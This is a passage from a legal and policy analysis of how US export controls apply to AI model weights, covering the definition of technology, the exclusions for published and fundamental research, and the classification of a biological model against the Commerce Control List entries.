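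If weights are technology, showing a controlled set to the visiting researcher from Brazil can be a deemed export. If they are software, the deemed export rule would cover them only as source code, and it is hard to describe learned numbers as code that somebody wrote. If they are neither, they may fall outside the regulations altogether, because a note in Part 734 excludes information that does not meet the definition of technology. That would be odd for an item that BIS tried to control worldwide, but no sentence in the EAR rules it out.

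The word "models" in the definition of technology does not by itself make AI models technology. It appears in a note to the definition, which says that technology can take any tangible or intangible form and gives blueprints, diagrams, models, formulae and tables as examples. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the word has been in the definition since at least 1996, long before today's AI models. The other examples in the list suggest that the drafters meant physical or mathematical models of a thing. The list also describes only the forms that information can take. A blueprint of a garden shed is not controlled technology, for example, and an AI model also has to contain or be information of the right sort.

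### What makes technology controlled

Many entries on the control list cover only technology that is "required" for a listed item. Part 772 of the EAR uses both "required" and "necessary", for different purposes, although Mayer Brown writes that the EAR use "required" where the statute behind them has "necessary". "Necessary" is part of the test for whether information is technology. "Required" then limits what a list entry controls to the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions".

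BIS explains this with the example of a product that is controlled only if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. Technologies A, B and C together allow a manufacturer to reach 399 megahertz, and adding D and E allows it to reach 400. Only D and E are "required", even though the controlled product can't be made without A, B and C.

The same reasoning would keep most general scientific models off the list. A model that predicts the shapes of proteins may help with thousands of projects, a few of them dangerous, much as technologies A, B and C help with both the slow product and the fast one. A model trained to solve the problem that separates a listed item from an unlisted one looks more like D or E. Having harmless uses as well would not be enough to exempt it, because BIS recognizes that different products may share required technology.

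The definition refers to "only that portion" of the technology, which makes sense for a set of drawings but not for weights, because usually no one can identify which numbers hold the controlled part. BIS has not said whether a small controlled portion makes the whole file controlled, so a cautious exporter would assume it does.

### Whether the weights contain controlled information

People who say that weights are controlled technology may mean that the file contains controlled information, that the model can produce such information on request, or that someone needs the weights to make a controlled item. One of these claims can be true of a model when the others are false.

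The definition of technology gives reasonable support to the idea that weights can contain it. It covers information in any form, including electronic media, so a controlled drawing is still technology when stored in an unusual file. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* takes the same approach to training data under the arms rules. It argues that a dataset reflecting the performance of listed weapons may be technical data, and that its content matters more than its file type.

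Nobody can open a file of weights and read a technical drawing in it. The EAR have special provisions for encrypted technology, which is also unreadable without the key, but none for information that a recipient might be able to recover from a model. They also do not specify how much information must be recoverable, or how easily. Whether weights count as technology therefore depends on how much of its training data a model retains.

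Most research on memorisation concerns language models. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) tested a public model with 6 billion parameters on its training text and estimated that it had memorised at least 1 percent. Larger models memorised more, and models were much more likely to reproduce a passage word for word if it appeared many times in the training data.

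Individual documents can differ greatly from the average. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) measured how likely various models were to reproduce short passages of books exactly. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of reproducing 50-token passages from about 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book. Yet the largest models had not memorised most of the books tested. The difference is probably because text from a famous book appears all over the internet, and so appears many times in the training data.

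In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated the upper limit on memorisation. They trained hundreds of small language models, with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. Some were trained on random strings, which contain no patterns and so can be reproduced only from memory. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter.

By this figure, the share of its training data that a scientific model could store depends heavily on the size of the dataset. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 40 billion parameters of Evo 2 could store about 1.4 × 10^11 bits. Its training run covered 9.3 trillion DNA letters, or about 1.9 × 10^13 bits at two bits per letter, so the weights could hold less than 1 percent of that data as raw sequence. A model with 2.5 billion parameters, trained on a laboratory's 100,000 unpublished measurements of 100 bits each, could store about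 9 billion bits, 900 times as much as the measurements contain.

These calculations are rough because Evo 2 has a different design from the models in the experiment, and earlier training may already have used up much of a model's capacity. But they suggest that a huge model trained once on public genomes can't memorise most of what it has seen, and that the risk is greater for a model fine-tuned repeatedly on a small, sensitive dataset. Such a model could in principle memorise all of the data, and the repetition makes memorisation more likely. The laboratory has the original data, so it can test the model for memorisation before deciding whether to share it.

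Even if a model could reproduce its training data perfectly, that would matter only if the data were themselves controlled technology, which decades of weather records are not.

### Whether the weights can produce it on request

A model can also combine things it has learned to produce information that was never in its training data. According to Just Security, frontier models can probably already generate technical information that the EAR and the ITAR control. According to Lawfare, the phrase "information necessary" in the EAR arguably covers the outputs of AI models.

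This argument is persuasive about outputs. If a model writes out controlled production instructions and someone sends them abroad, the rules should apply as they would if a person had written them. But the weights are not necessarily the same technology before anyone has asked for the instructions. Similarly, an engineer who can draw a controlled component from memory does not export the drawing by traveling to Japan unless she releases what she knows.

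The structure of the control list supports the same conclusion. When BIS controls the means of making something, it usually lists them separately, as it does with production equipment. The general definition of technology has no clause for things that could generate controlled information. A file of weights is easier to copy than an engineer and can answer questions all day without supervision. These differences are a strong reason to write a new rule, but they do little to show that the old definition already covers weights. Just Security makes the related point that the existing frameworks were designed for discrete transfers.

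A laboratory should still test what its model can produce. The results may show that the weights contain controlled training data, and they are relevant to the separate rule against knowingly helping a foreign weapons programme. But a model's ability to produce controlled information is not by itself a clear reason to require a licence for an ordinary transfer to a trusted partner.

### Whether someone needs the weights to make a controlled item

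The text most directly supports controlling weights when they are needed to make a listed item, because both "necessary" and "required" concern the link between the weights and the item. That link is also the hardest to prove, since the exporter has to identify the item and then show what the model contributes that brings the item within the list.

Suppose a laboratory trains a model on unpublished engineering data to design the larger fermenters that 2B352 covers. If the model supplies the design feature that brings a tank within the entry, and engineers have no other source for it, the weights are a plausible example of required technology. The weights of a general model that helps the same engineers choose pipes and write reports are not. The status of a model that only makes the design work faster is less clear, because the EAR do not specify whether information is "necessary" when skilled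 people could do without it. Many scientific models save time on tasks that were already possible.

The government has not always made this link explicit. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic did not identify any item for which the company's models were necessary or required. A laboratory whose model was trained in a single scientific field can at least make a short list of candidate items and check each one. Its lawyers need the scientists to explain what the model adds to what a competent team abroad could already do.

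## When published weights and fundamental research fall outside control

The EAR do not apply to weights that the laboratory has published, or to weights that come from fundamental research and that the laboratory intends to publish. This holds even if its lawyers conclude that the weights are technology needed to make a listed item. Both exclusions are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (Part 734), with published information covered in section 734.7 and fundamental research in section 734.8. The nuclear rules have their own exemptions, with different conditions.

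Under the exclusions, a laboratory may be free to post a file publicly online even though it would need a licence to send the same file to one colleague in Japan.

### The 1985 directive

The policy behind the fundamental research exclusion dates from the Cold War, when officials feared that the Soviet bloc was acquiring American technology through universities and federal laboratories. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF) sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study of the problem, chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The study concluded in 1982 that a good deal of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that open scientific communication had contributed little to the loss.

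In 1985, President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It set a policy of leaving the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the funding agency is supposed to classify it, and to decide on classification before awarding the money. The directive covers laboratories as well as universities.

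Scientists had fought hard for this, and the editorial *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* called the directive a milestone. Another commentary from the time, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, found a loophole in the directive and its accompanying memorandum. One gap is clear from the directive's text, which forbids other restrictions on unclassified research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". Export controls rest on statutes, so a laboratory that sends a file abroad can't rely on the directive and has to meet the conditions in the EAR.

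The government still says it supports the policy. The Defense Department reaffirmed it for research done under contract in a memorandum, which AAU reproduces in *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) describes American research as open and promises to streamline outdated export controls. But it also calls for automated vetting of research proposals and a ban on fundamental research funding for "high-risk entities".

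Funding terms of this kind can forbid what export law allows. According to Bureau of Industry and Security guidance, a collaboration limited to fundamental research needs no licence even if the partner is on the Entity List, the bureau's list of foreign organisations subject to special licence requirements. Yet Hsiao (2026) reports in *US-funded researchers barred from working with blacklisted Chinese entities from 2027* that the NSF plans to bar the researchers it funds from working with organisations on the government's restricted-party lists in fiscal 2027. A university co-author with an NSF grant would have to follow the NSF's stricter rule.

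### What counts as published

Under section 734.7, unclassified technology or software counts as published once someone makes it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Examples include placing it in an open library, distributing it at a public conference and posting it on a website anyone can visit. A laboratory that puts weights on Hugging Face for anyone to download and share meets this test. The EAR then no longer covers the weights, even if they would have matched an entry on the control list.

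The laboratory doesn't need a licence for the upload either. Official questions and answers in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) dealt with a scientist who wanted to send a paper on controlled technology to a foreign journal. The scientist needed no licence, because the EAR did not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". BIS has since replaced that guidance, but section 734.7 still doesn't require anyone to ask permission before publishing.

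Many developers require users to register or apply before downloading weights. If the site gives the file to anyone who supplies a name and an email address, the weights are probably still published, since section 734.7 includes subscriptions open to any individual. If the laboratory reviews each request and accepts only certain applicants, such as university researchers, it has not made the file available to the public.

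Charging for the file is no longer enough to keep it subject to the EAR. Under the 2011 Code of Federal Regulations, a technical handbook that cost $500 to produce and sold for $15,000 remained subject to the EAR because its price exceeded the cost of reproduction and distribution. BIS dropped the price limit when it rewrote the definitions in 2016.

The licence attached to the weights affects whether they count as published. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) made this point about 4E091, whose exemption for published weights used the same definition. A licence that forbids recipients to pass the file on clearly restricts further dissemination. If a licence forbids only certain uses, such as weapons work, and lets anyone redistribute the file, the weights probably still count as published. However, such licences often require recipients to impose the same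 conditions on anyone they pass the file to, which a strict reader could call a restriction on dissemination. Adding limits on use as a safeguard therefore makes a laboratory's legal position slightly worse, and a laboratory that wants certainty would choose a permissive licence without them.

Publishing a file of model weights takes only that file outside export control. If the Argonne team trained the public GenSLMs weights further on unpublished measurements, the new weights would be unpublished technology, and the team would have to check separately whether they are controlled.

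### Who may decide to publish

Section 734.8 excludes technology and software that arise during, or result from, fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish, so it can apply before anything is public. Fundamental research here means research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which the researchers "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons".

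Whether researchers may publish depends on their employer, their funder and the contracts they have signed, not on BIS. Weights qualify only if the researchers are free to publish them without restriction, but the EAR allow some reviews beforehand. A sponsor may check that the researchers do not reveal proprietary information it gave them, and anyone may check for patent problems if this causes only a temporary delay. If a company can veto publication for any other reason, the weights do not qualify while it holds that veto.

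Even a permitted review is more difficult for weights than for a paper. If a reactor company finds its confidential dimensions in a draft article, the scientists delete the sentence, but if a model can reproduce those dimensions, the laboratory may have to retrain it or keep the weights restricted.

The rules are more generous to national laboratories. Federal agencies and federally funded research and development centres, which include the contractor-run national laboratories, may use "any appropriate system" to control what their scientists release. The biologist's weights can therefore still qualify as fundamental research while her laboratory reviews them.

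Government-funded research under specific national security controls qualifies as fundamental research only once the researchers have satisfied those controls and are free to publish. Examples of such controls in the EAR include a government right to withhold permission to publish and limits on sharing unpublished results with foreigners. A general reminder to obey export law does not count as a specific control.

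This distinction could determine whether the EAR applies to many Genesis Mission models. A contract clause that only repeats the executive order's requirement to comply with export law would leave the exclusion intact. A model-sharing agreement that restricts the weights to vetted members of a joint team would probably remove it. The Energy Department may have good reasons to want such an agreement, but the EAR would probably then apply to the weights.

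Meeting the conditions in the EAR doesn't excuse a scientist from other obligations. The 2011 Code of Federal Regulations included the case of a researcher whose Energy Department grant required clearance before publication. The paper was outside the EAR, but publishing it without clearance could expose the researcher to penalties under other laws.

### Whether weights are a result of research

Both exclusions cover only information and software. A fermenter that a university team builds during an open research project is still subject to the EAR, even if the team publishes papers about it. Someone could argue that weights are more like the fermenter than the papers, because a training run manufactures them and people use them as a tool.

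The text of the regulations favours treating model weights like the research paper. Weights are not a physical commodity, and if they are technology, as BIS assumed in 2025, they are the kind of thing section 734.8 covers. They don't have to be the intended result of the research, because the section includes technology that "arises during" it. Section 734.7 also supports this reading. Its list of material that researchers may submit for publication includes computer-readable datasets, algorithms and "some other representation of knowledge", which describes a file of learned numbers fairly well.

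The purpose of the project still matters. Training a model to find out whether a genetic language model can spot new variants is research that scientists ordinarily publish, while retraining a model every quarter for a reactor company's engineers is closer to running a product. NSDD-189 expressly contrasts fundamental research with industrial development and production. BIS left that contrast out of its own definition, but industrial teams will often have accepted proprietary restrictions that disqualify their work anyway.

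A research project can produce some technology that qualifies as fundamental research and some that does not. Developers of scientific models sometimes publish a paper but keep the weights, as EvolutionaryScale did at first with the largest version of ESM3. If a laboratory does the same, the paper is outside the EAR, but the weights are not. Once researchers or their institution decide to keep part of the results restricted or proprietary, that part becomes subject to the EAR if it meets the other tests. The weights therefore qualify only if the researchers intend to publish them too.

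### Sending the file to one partner first

A private transfer is therefore the hard case. For example, the biologist might want to send the virus model to her colleague in Osaka in January, two months before a joint paper is due to appear.

If the laboratory has already decided to post the weights alongside the paper, and nobody has restricted them, the transfer is outside the EAR. Section 734.7 covers submissions to foreign co-authors and to researchers conducting fundamental research, if the sender intends the material to become public once a journal accepts it. Section 734.8 leads to the same result. A later rejection doesn't matter much, because according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication counts whether or not a journal accepts it.

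The laboratory might also ask the colleague to keep the file private until March. The EAR do not directly address this, but section 734.7 covers submissions to journal reviewers, who normally keep manuscripts confidential, so a short period of confidentiality can't always prevent material from counting as published.

If the laboratory plans to publish the paper but share the weights only with its Japanese partner, neither exclusion applies, because it doesn't intend to make the weights public. This is true even though the partner may be a co-author and a fundamental researcher. The laboratory has to classify the weights and check whether sending them to Japan requires a licence. Often it won't, since most technology is unlisted.

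The rules are difficult to apply when a laboratory has not decided whether to publish its weights, which is probably common. The laboratory may want to see what the model can do first. Its lawyers could argue that an intention to publish, subject to the laboratory's own review, is enough to exclude the weights from the EAR. That reading is fair if the review is there to catch problems in a planned release, but weak if release is only a possibility. A cautious laboratory would treat the weights as subject to the EAR until it has a plan to publish them.

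The laboratory could also change its mind about publishing the weights after sending the file. The weights would then become subject to the EAR, but section 734.8 doesn't specify what happens to copies already abroad, so the colleague in Osaka would be wise to check with the laboratory before forwarding a copy to Singapore.

### Why the open release goes free

If the virus model matched a list entry that required a licence for Japan, the laboratory would need one to send the weights to a known scientist there who had agreed in writing not to pass them on. It could still post the weights publicly without a licence, making them available even to scientists in countries where BIS would have refused one.

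Published weights fall outside control partly because, once a file is public, a licence requirement burdens honest users and stops almost nobody else. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would require developers to check who their users are, which would destroy open access and hold back American research while doing little about foreign risks. Foreign developers also publish their own models. Lawfare notes that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model the day after the Commerce Department's June 2026 order restricted two of Anthropic's closed models.

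The other part is the Corson study's argument that American science depends on open exchange and loses little through it. Officials have applied similar reasoning to weights. According to Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce Department agency, weighed the benefits of open models against the risks they add and concluded in July 2024 that the government should not restrict them "at this time". A rule requiring permission to publish would also invite free-speech objections, although Vagle considers it unclear whether weights are speech in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026).

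*The Open Weight Paradox* criticises the 2025 rule for controlling a narrow class of closed models and leaving most open ones alone. This is a problem because publishing weights is riskier than keeping them closed. Once weights are published, the laboratory cannot recall them, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes, or oversee what people do with them, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds.

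This objection is strong because the rule allows more than its practical rationale justifies. That rationale explains why BIS should ignore a file that is already on thousands of computers, but not why the first upload, when the file is still on one computer, should be exempt from control. That exemption has to be justified by the value of open science. But the argument for open science was developed for papers, which readers have to understand and apply, whereas weights are already a working tool.

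BIS already controls some published files. Under section 734.7, files for making certain firearms stay subject to the EAR even after someone posts them online, if they are ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. Some published encryption software also stays subject to the EAR. BIS could write a similar exception for dangerous weights but has not, and the firearms clause is much too specific to cover them.

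Other options are also less drastic than controlling publication. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. This is easier with government-trained models than with a private company's because, without a licensing rule, the government can decline to release the file or attach conditions when it funds the work.

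### Where controls can still act after release

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints, where they can still block something a user needs. This general approach seems right, though the useful chokepoints for a biological model differ from those for a frontier chatbot.

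Advanced chips are the obvious chokepoint for frontier models but a poor one for scientific models, which take far less computing power to train and even less to use once the weights have been downloaded.

Controls on physical equipment are more promising. 2B352 still applies to the fermenter needed to carry out a biological process, even if the model that helped design the process has been published. The EAR also restrict certain activities by Americans that support foreign nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programmes. An American who helps such a programme use a downloaded model could therefore break the law even though the model is outside the EAR.

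The outputs of a public model may still be controlled. Just Security argues that control depends on the content of information, regardless of who or what produced it. If so, a laboratory that publishes a model's weights has not published every set of instructions the model could generate. BIS would struggle to enforce this control against someone abroad who runs the model privately and keeps the answer.

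All these measures leave the weights in circulation. Only the decision whether to release them can keep them out of the wrong hands, and a national laboratory will often make that decision for a government-trained model.

### How a laboratory clears a model

Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Overview* (2020) restates the general rule that technology or software from fundamental research is outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it. No national laboratory appears to have published a full account of how it applied that rule to a particular set of weights. For example, there seems to be no public record of an export-control review before the release of GenSLMs.

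The closest documented process is the Energy Department's review of contributions to the Genesis Open Models Initiative. The review examines what goes into a model, so it can keep out a restricted dataset. It can't show what the finished weights can do, because a model may combine harmless material in ways that no single contributor would notice.

The conditions in the EAR suggest what a review of the weights themselves should include. For the virus model, the reviewer would first rule out classified information and anything under another agency's control, since an intention to publish doesn't remove those restrictions. The reviewer would then read the grant, the contracts and the licence of any company model the team built on, to see whether the laboratory is free to publish. Next, the scientists would test whether the weights reproduce sensitive training data and how they could help someone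 trying to make a virus more dangerous. The EAR don't require that last test for publication, so the laboratory has good reason to make it part of its own review.

If the answer is yes, the laboratory should choose the licence and record the decision, with the date and the exact version of the file, before anyone sends a copy to Osaka. The EAR don't require such a record, but without one it would be hard to prove later that the laboratory intended to publish. If the answer is no, the file stays subject to the EAR, and the laboratory has to check it against the control list.

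Much of this work could happen before training starts, when agencies are already supposed to consider classification under NSDD-189 and the team can still leave out a risky dataset.

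## Checking a biological model against the control lists

If the laboratory keeps the virus model's weights unpublished, someone there has to check them against the Commerce Control List and assign an ECCN. No entry names biological AI models, so that person has to decide whether any of the entries BIS wrote for microbes, genes, tanks and laboratory instruments covers the weights.

Only one of these entries, 1E001, is likely to matter for weights. It covers technology for making dangerous microbes and their genes, and it is often unclear whether a model falls under it. Whether the model is covered rarely matters for a partner in Japan, because BIS no longer requires a licence to send most such technology to close allies. But the laboratory's need for a licence can depend on it if the partner is in Singapore.

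### Where the biological entries come from

Most of the entries come from lists kept by the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinate export controls against chemical and biological weapons. The group was formed in 1985, after a United Nations investigation into chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq war found that precursor chemicals and equipment had come from several Western states, according to *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025). It extended its controls to biological weapons in 1991 and now consists of 42 countries and the European Union. Members agree on the lists by consensus, and each government then writes them into its own law.

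BIS takes time to adopt the group's changes. The group agreed on a clarification about viral genes in March 2022, and BIS adopted it in January 2023. The laboratory has to follow the American text, so a classifier who reads only the group's lists may apply a change that is not yet in American law. For example, neosaxitoxin, a shellfish poison, was EAR99 in BIS's December 2023 text. A rule BIS issued a year later records the group's decision to control it (Federal Register, 2024).

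### Live microbes and their genes

The first entry to check is 1C351, which covers human and animal pathogens and toxins. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Allied Governments Favorable Treatment* (2023) sets out the entry's text, which lists 59 numbered items for viruses, 22 for bacteria, 21 for toxins and two for fungi. The entry covers a pathogen if it is an isolated live culture, even a dormant or dried one, and a toxin if it has been isolated or extracted. It applies to any quantity and includes weakened strains. A file of weights is neither a culture nor a toxin, so 1C351 does not cover it.

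The entry identifies most agents by name, which suits microbes found in nature better than sequences that a model has proposed. The Australia Group's latest *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026) applies to agents that are "de novo synthesized", meaning built from scratch, but only if the result is a listed agent. BIS gives technical tests for identifying the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus and dangerous bird flu viruses. For most other agents it gives only a name, and the entry doesn't specify how many changes a designed virus can have before the name no longer applies.

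The next entry, 1C353, covers genetic elements and genetically modified organisms. For a listed virus, it covers any gene specific to that virus, whether or not the gene is dangerous on its own. A 2023 rule in the Federal Register, *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings*, made explicit that this includes the proteins such genes produce. For a listed bacterium or fungus, the entry covers only genes that are a significant health hazard or could "endow or enhance pathogenicity". BIS defines that phrase to mean that adding the gene is likely to make an organism more usable for deliberately causing disease or death.

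A genome model outputs sequences, so it matters whether a sequence in a text file is a "genetic element". The better reading is that a written sequence is information about a genetic element, and becomes a 1C353 item when someone makes the DNA. BIS lists genetic elements among materials and describes them as things a chemist can synthesise. Its examples include genomes, a word people use for both data and molecules, but the other examples are all physical, such as chromosomes, plasmids (small loops of DNA) and inactivated organisms.

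### Technology for making them

The relevant technology entry, 1E001, covers technology for the "development" or "production" of items in many materials entries, including 1C351 and 1C353. A separate entry, 1E351, covers technology for disposing of these items and will rarely apply to a model.

1E001 appears to fit a design model well. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) defines development as all stages before production, such as design research, design analysis and design data. A model that proposes changes to a viral gene is useful at those stages.

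Under the American rules, it would be unwise to assume that a model used only for design needs no licence on biological weapons grounds. The heading of 1E001 includes development, and its licence table applies to the technology for these items without limiting it to production or disposal. A lawyer could still argue that no licence is needed, because section 742.2 of the EAR, where BIS sets out the licence requirements for biological items, mentions technology for the "production and/or disposal" of these microbes and leaves out development.

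The "required" test is harder to apply. It limits 1E001 to information peculiarly responsible for the controlled characteristics of the item. A virus that BIS lists by name has no measure like a fermenter's volume, and its controlled characteristic seems to be that it is that virus. The information most responsible for that is the genome sequence. For most of the listed viruses, the sequence is in a public database, so the EAR do not cover it. A model that predicts how a mutation affects, for example, the stability of a viral protein adds useful information, but the entry does not control the virus on the basis of such properties.

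Unlike viral genes, bacterial genes fall under 1C353 only if they are hazardous or could enhance pathogenicity. If a laboratory trained a model to recognise such genes in a listed bacterium, the model would supply information about the property that brings them within the entry. So although 1C353 covers more viral genes than bacterial ones, 1E001 probably applies more readily to a model of bacterial genes.

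The entry also fits some models that don't propose sequences. Production means growing, purifying and preserving the organism, so a model trained on a laboratory's unpublished records of growing a listed bacterium would be a clearer example of production technology than any genome model.

### Production equipment

Entry 2B352 covers the equipment and is based on the Australia Group's 2025 list, whose thresholds are mostly sizes and rates. The list includes fermenters that hold 20 litres or more, and centrifugal separators that handle more than 100 litres an hour and meet certain other conditions. Entry 2B352 also covers DNA synthesisers, which build strands of DNA from chemicals. The group lists those that are at least partly automated and designed to make continuous strands more than 500 letters long.

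2B352 covers equipment, so it can affect a model's weights only through the related technology entries, as with the model for designing fermenters. This equipment control matters here mainly because BIS attached a software control, 2D352, to the DNA synthesisers. 2D352 is the closest thing on the list to a control on biological design tools.

### 2D352, the nearest precedent

2D352 covers software that is both designed for the DNA synthesisers and assemblers in 2B352 and "capable of designing and building functional genetic elements from digital sequence data". Such software takes a digital sequence and directs the machine to turn it into working DNA.

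BIS developed this control under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in which Congress told the government to identify emerging technologies essential to national security. In its proposal, the agency explained that someone could use the software to generate pathogens and toxins without acquiring any controlled organism or gene (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020). Controls on physical materials would then miss the transfer of the software that made this possible. The same argument applies in part to a design model, which can also supply by computer something that a weapons maker would otherwise have to get from a controlled sample or years of experiments.

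The control was adopted quickly by export control standards. BIS proposed it in November 2020. The Australia Group agreed to it at a virtual meeting in May 2021, then adopted it by a silence procedure, in which a measure passes if no member objects by a deadline. BIS published its final rule in the Federal Register (2021) on 5 October, eleven months after the proposal. BIS expected the rule to lead to about 15 additional licence applications.

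Only four respondents commented, but two of their objections would come up again with any control on models. One respondent complained that "capable of" covers products regardless of their purpose. An exporter might not know that its software could do something it was never designed to do. BIS replied that limiting the control to software designed for generating pathogens would have made it far too narrow and left gaps for weapons makers to exploit. This is a fair answer for a small class of programs that run a particular kind of machine, but it would be less convincing for protein models, because many ordinary research tools may be capable of something dangerous that their developers may not have tested for.

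Another respondent worried that the control would damage research with allies. BIS answered that exporting the software to Australia Group countries generally requires no licence, so most collaboration could continue. BIS could say this because the group had adopted the control too, and other governments were going to apply the same rule. This also met a third respondent's request that BIS avoid acting alone.

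A genome model falls outside 2D352 for three reasons. First, the entry covers software, and weights on their own probably are not software. Second, the software must be designed for a synthesiser. Even if BIS treated the weights and the program that runs them as a single product, developers usually design a genome model to predict sequences, and a scientist can read the results, publish them or send them to a company that makes DNA. Third, the software must be able to both design and build, and a model that only proposes a sequence cannot build it.

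The Genesis Mission's platform is supposed to connect AI models to robotic laboratories, which could bring some systems under 2D352. If a national laboratory built a program that takes a scientist's request, uses a genome model to choose a sequence and then operates a synthesiser covered by 2B352, that program could well meet both conditions. The weights inside it would still not be a program, but 2E001 covers technology for developing 2D352 software, so the laboratory would have to consider whether the weights are required to develop the program. It would do better to keep the genome model separate from the synthesiser software, so that it can share the model without having to settle whether 2E001 applies.

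### Instruments that produce training data

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed AI and biology through controls on laboratory equipment. *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025) created 3A069, which covers two kinds of instrument. The first is the high-end flow cytometer, which measures many features of individual cells as they pass a detector. The control applies to cytometers that have at least 26 detectors or channels or are specially designed for spectral analysis. The second is a type of mass spectrometer specially designed to study whole proteins. Instruments that the Food and Drug Administration has cleared as medical devices are exempt.

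BIS controlled the instruments because they produce large, high-quality biological datasets, which it was concerned some countries would use to train AI for military purposes. Its examples were human performance enhancement, brain-machine interfaces, synthetic materials inspired by biology and "possibly biological weapons". It also described the data as suitable for developing biological design tools, a category that includes many protein and genome models.

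BIS did not put the data or the models on the list. The accompanying technology entry, 3E069, covers know-how for developing or producing the instruments, but not the measurements scientists make with them. A laboratory can therefore train a model on data from a controlled cytometer without the instrument's control extending to the weights.

The instrument rule took effect three days after 4E091, the control on frontier weights. Within a week, BIS had restricted the largest general models and some of the machines that supply biological data, while a mid-sized biological model trained on that data remained outside both controls. The instrument rule was interim, with comments due by March 2025. BIS expected it to add about 1,170 licence applications a year, compared with the 15 it had expected from 2D352.

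### Arms rules and weapons uses

Another check, which does not depend on the Commerce entries, is against Category XIV of the US Munitions List. BIS warns in its notes to 1C351 and 1C353 that modified biological agents may belong there. The category concerns agents altered in ways that would make them more effective as weapons, and the related technical data. A peaceful purpose may not be enough to keep the model out of the category, so the laboratory should look at what the modifications in its data would be expected to do.

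Category XIV should rarely cover an ordinary research model. When BIS proposed 2D352, one respondent claimed that Category XIV already covered the synthesiser software. BIS disagreed, saying the software was a civilian item that also had military uses. A similar argument would apply to a model for vaccine design, but not to one trained on a defence programme's data about altered pathogens.

The second check is the rule against knowingly helping a weapons programme. For biological weapons, the rule is in section 744.4 of the EAR and covers every destination. Knowledge includes awareness that such use is highly probable, so an exporter can't avoid the rule by not asking. This is the only biological control that clearly applies to weights whatever their ECCN. But it depends on what the laboratory knows about the recipient, so it gives no protection if a trusted partner later loses the file or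 passes it on.

### A worked example

Suppose the biologist's team further trains a public genome model on 50,000 unpublished measurements of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus listed in 1C351. The measurements show how mutations affect the heat stability of the virus's outer proteins. The team wants a vaccine that needs less refrigeration. The colleague in Osaka has asked for the model's weights, which the laboratory does not plan to publish.

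The classifier can rule out most entries quickly. The file contains no live virus, which excludes 1C351, and no DNA, which excludes 1C353. It is not equipment or an instrument, so 2B352 and 3A069 do not apply. Nobody designed it for a synthesiser, so 2D352 does not apply. If the team also sends a tube of DNA carrying the virus's genes, the tube is a separate export and falls under 1C353.

The remaining entry, 1E001, arguably applies because the model helps scientists design genes for chikungunya proteins, and any gene specific to a listed virus is a 1C353 item. The genes' intended use in a vaccine doesn't change this. BIS puts finished vaccines in a less strict entry, 1C991, and excludes technology for them from 1E001, but under the Australia Group's definition, a product is a vaccine only once a regulator has authorised its sale or a clinical trial, and until then a candidate is still a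 genetic element.

The argument against controlling the weights is stronger. The team could already make the gene from the public sequence. The model adds heat stability, which is not why the gene is on the list. On this reading, the weights are not "required" for a controlled item and are EAR99. The same reasoning applies to the measurements, so it would not matter much if the model had memorised them.

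BIS has published no decision on a model like this, and a reasonable official could disagree with the classifier's conclusion. That conclusion would be weaker if the team had trained the model to produce complete working viral genomes, and weaker still if the training data were records of how to grow and purify the virus.

The virus a model learned from also matters. BIS's list includes "severe acute respiratory syndrome-related coronavirus". Taxonomists have used that species name for both the virus behind the 2003 SARS outbreak and the COVID-19 virus, which GenSLMs learned from. The entry's wording seems to cover both, but a laboratory with a model built on GenSLMs would be wise to check with BIS.

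### The same file for Japan and for Singapore

Until December 2023, a laboratory needed a licence to send 1E001 technology for listed pathogens to any country, including Canada. BIS then removed the requirement for Australia Group members. In 2021 it had approved about 1,000 applications to send pathogens, genetic elements and related technology to those countries and refused none. It also reasoned that every member has an effective export control system with comparable licence requirements.

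Japan is a member, so the biologist can send the chikungunya weights to Osaka without a licence on biological weapons grounds, even if 1E001 covers them. BIS still requires a licence for every destination for technology to produce ricin or saxitoxin, two toxins that the Chemical Weapons Convention also restricts.

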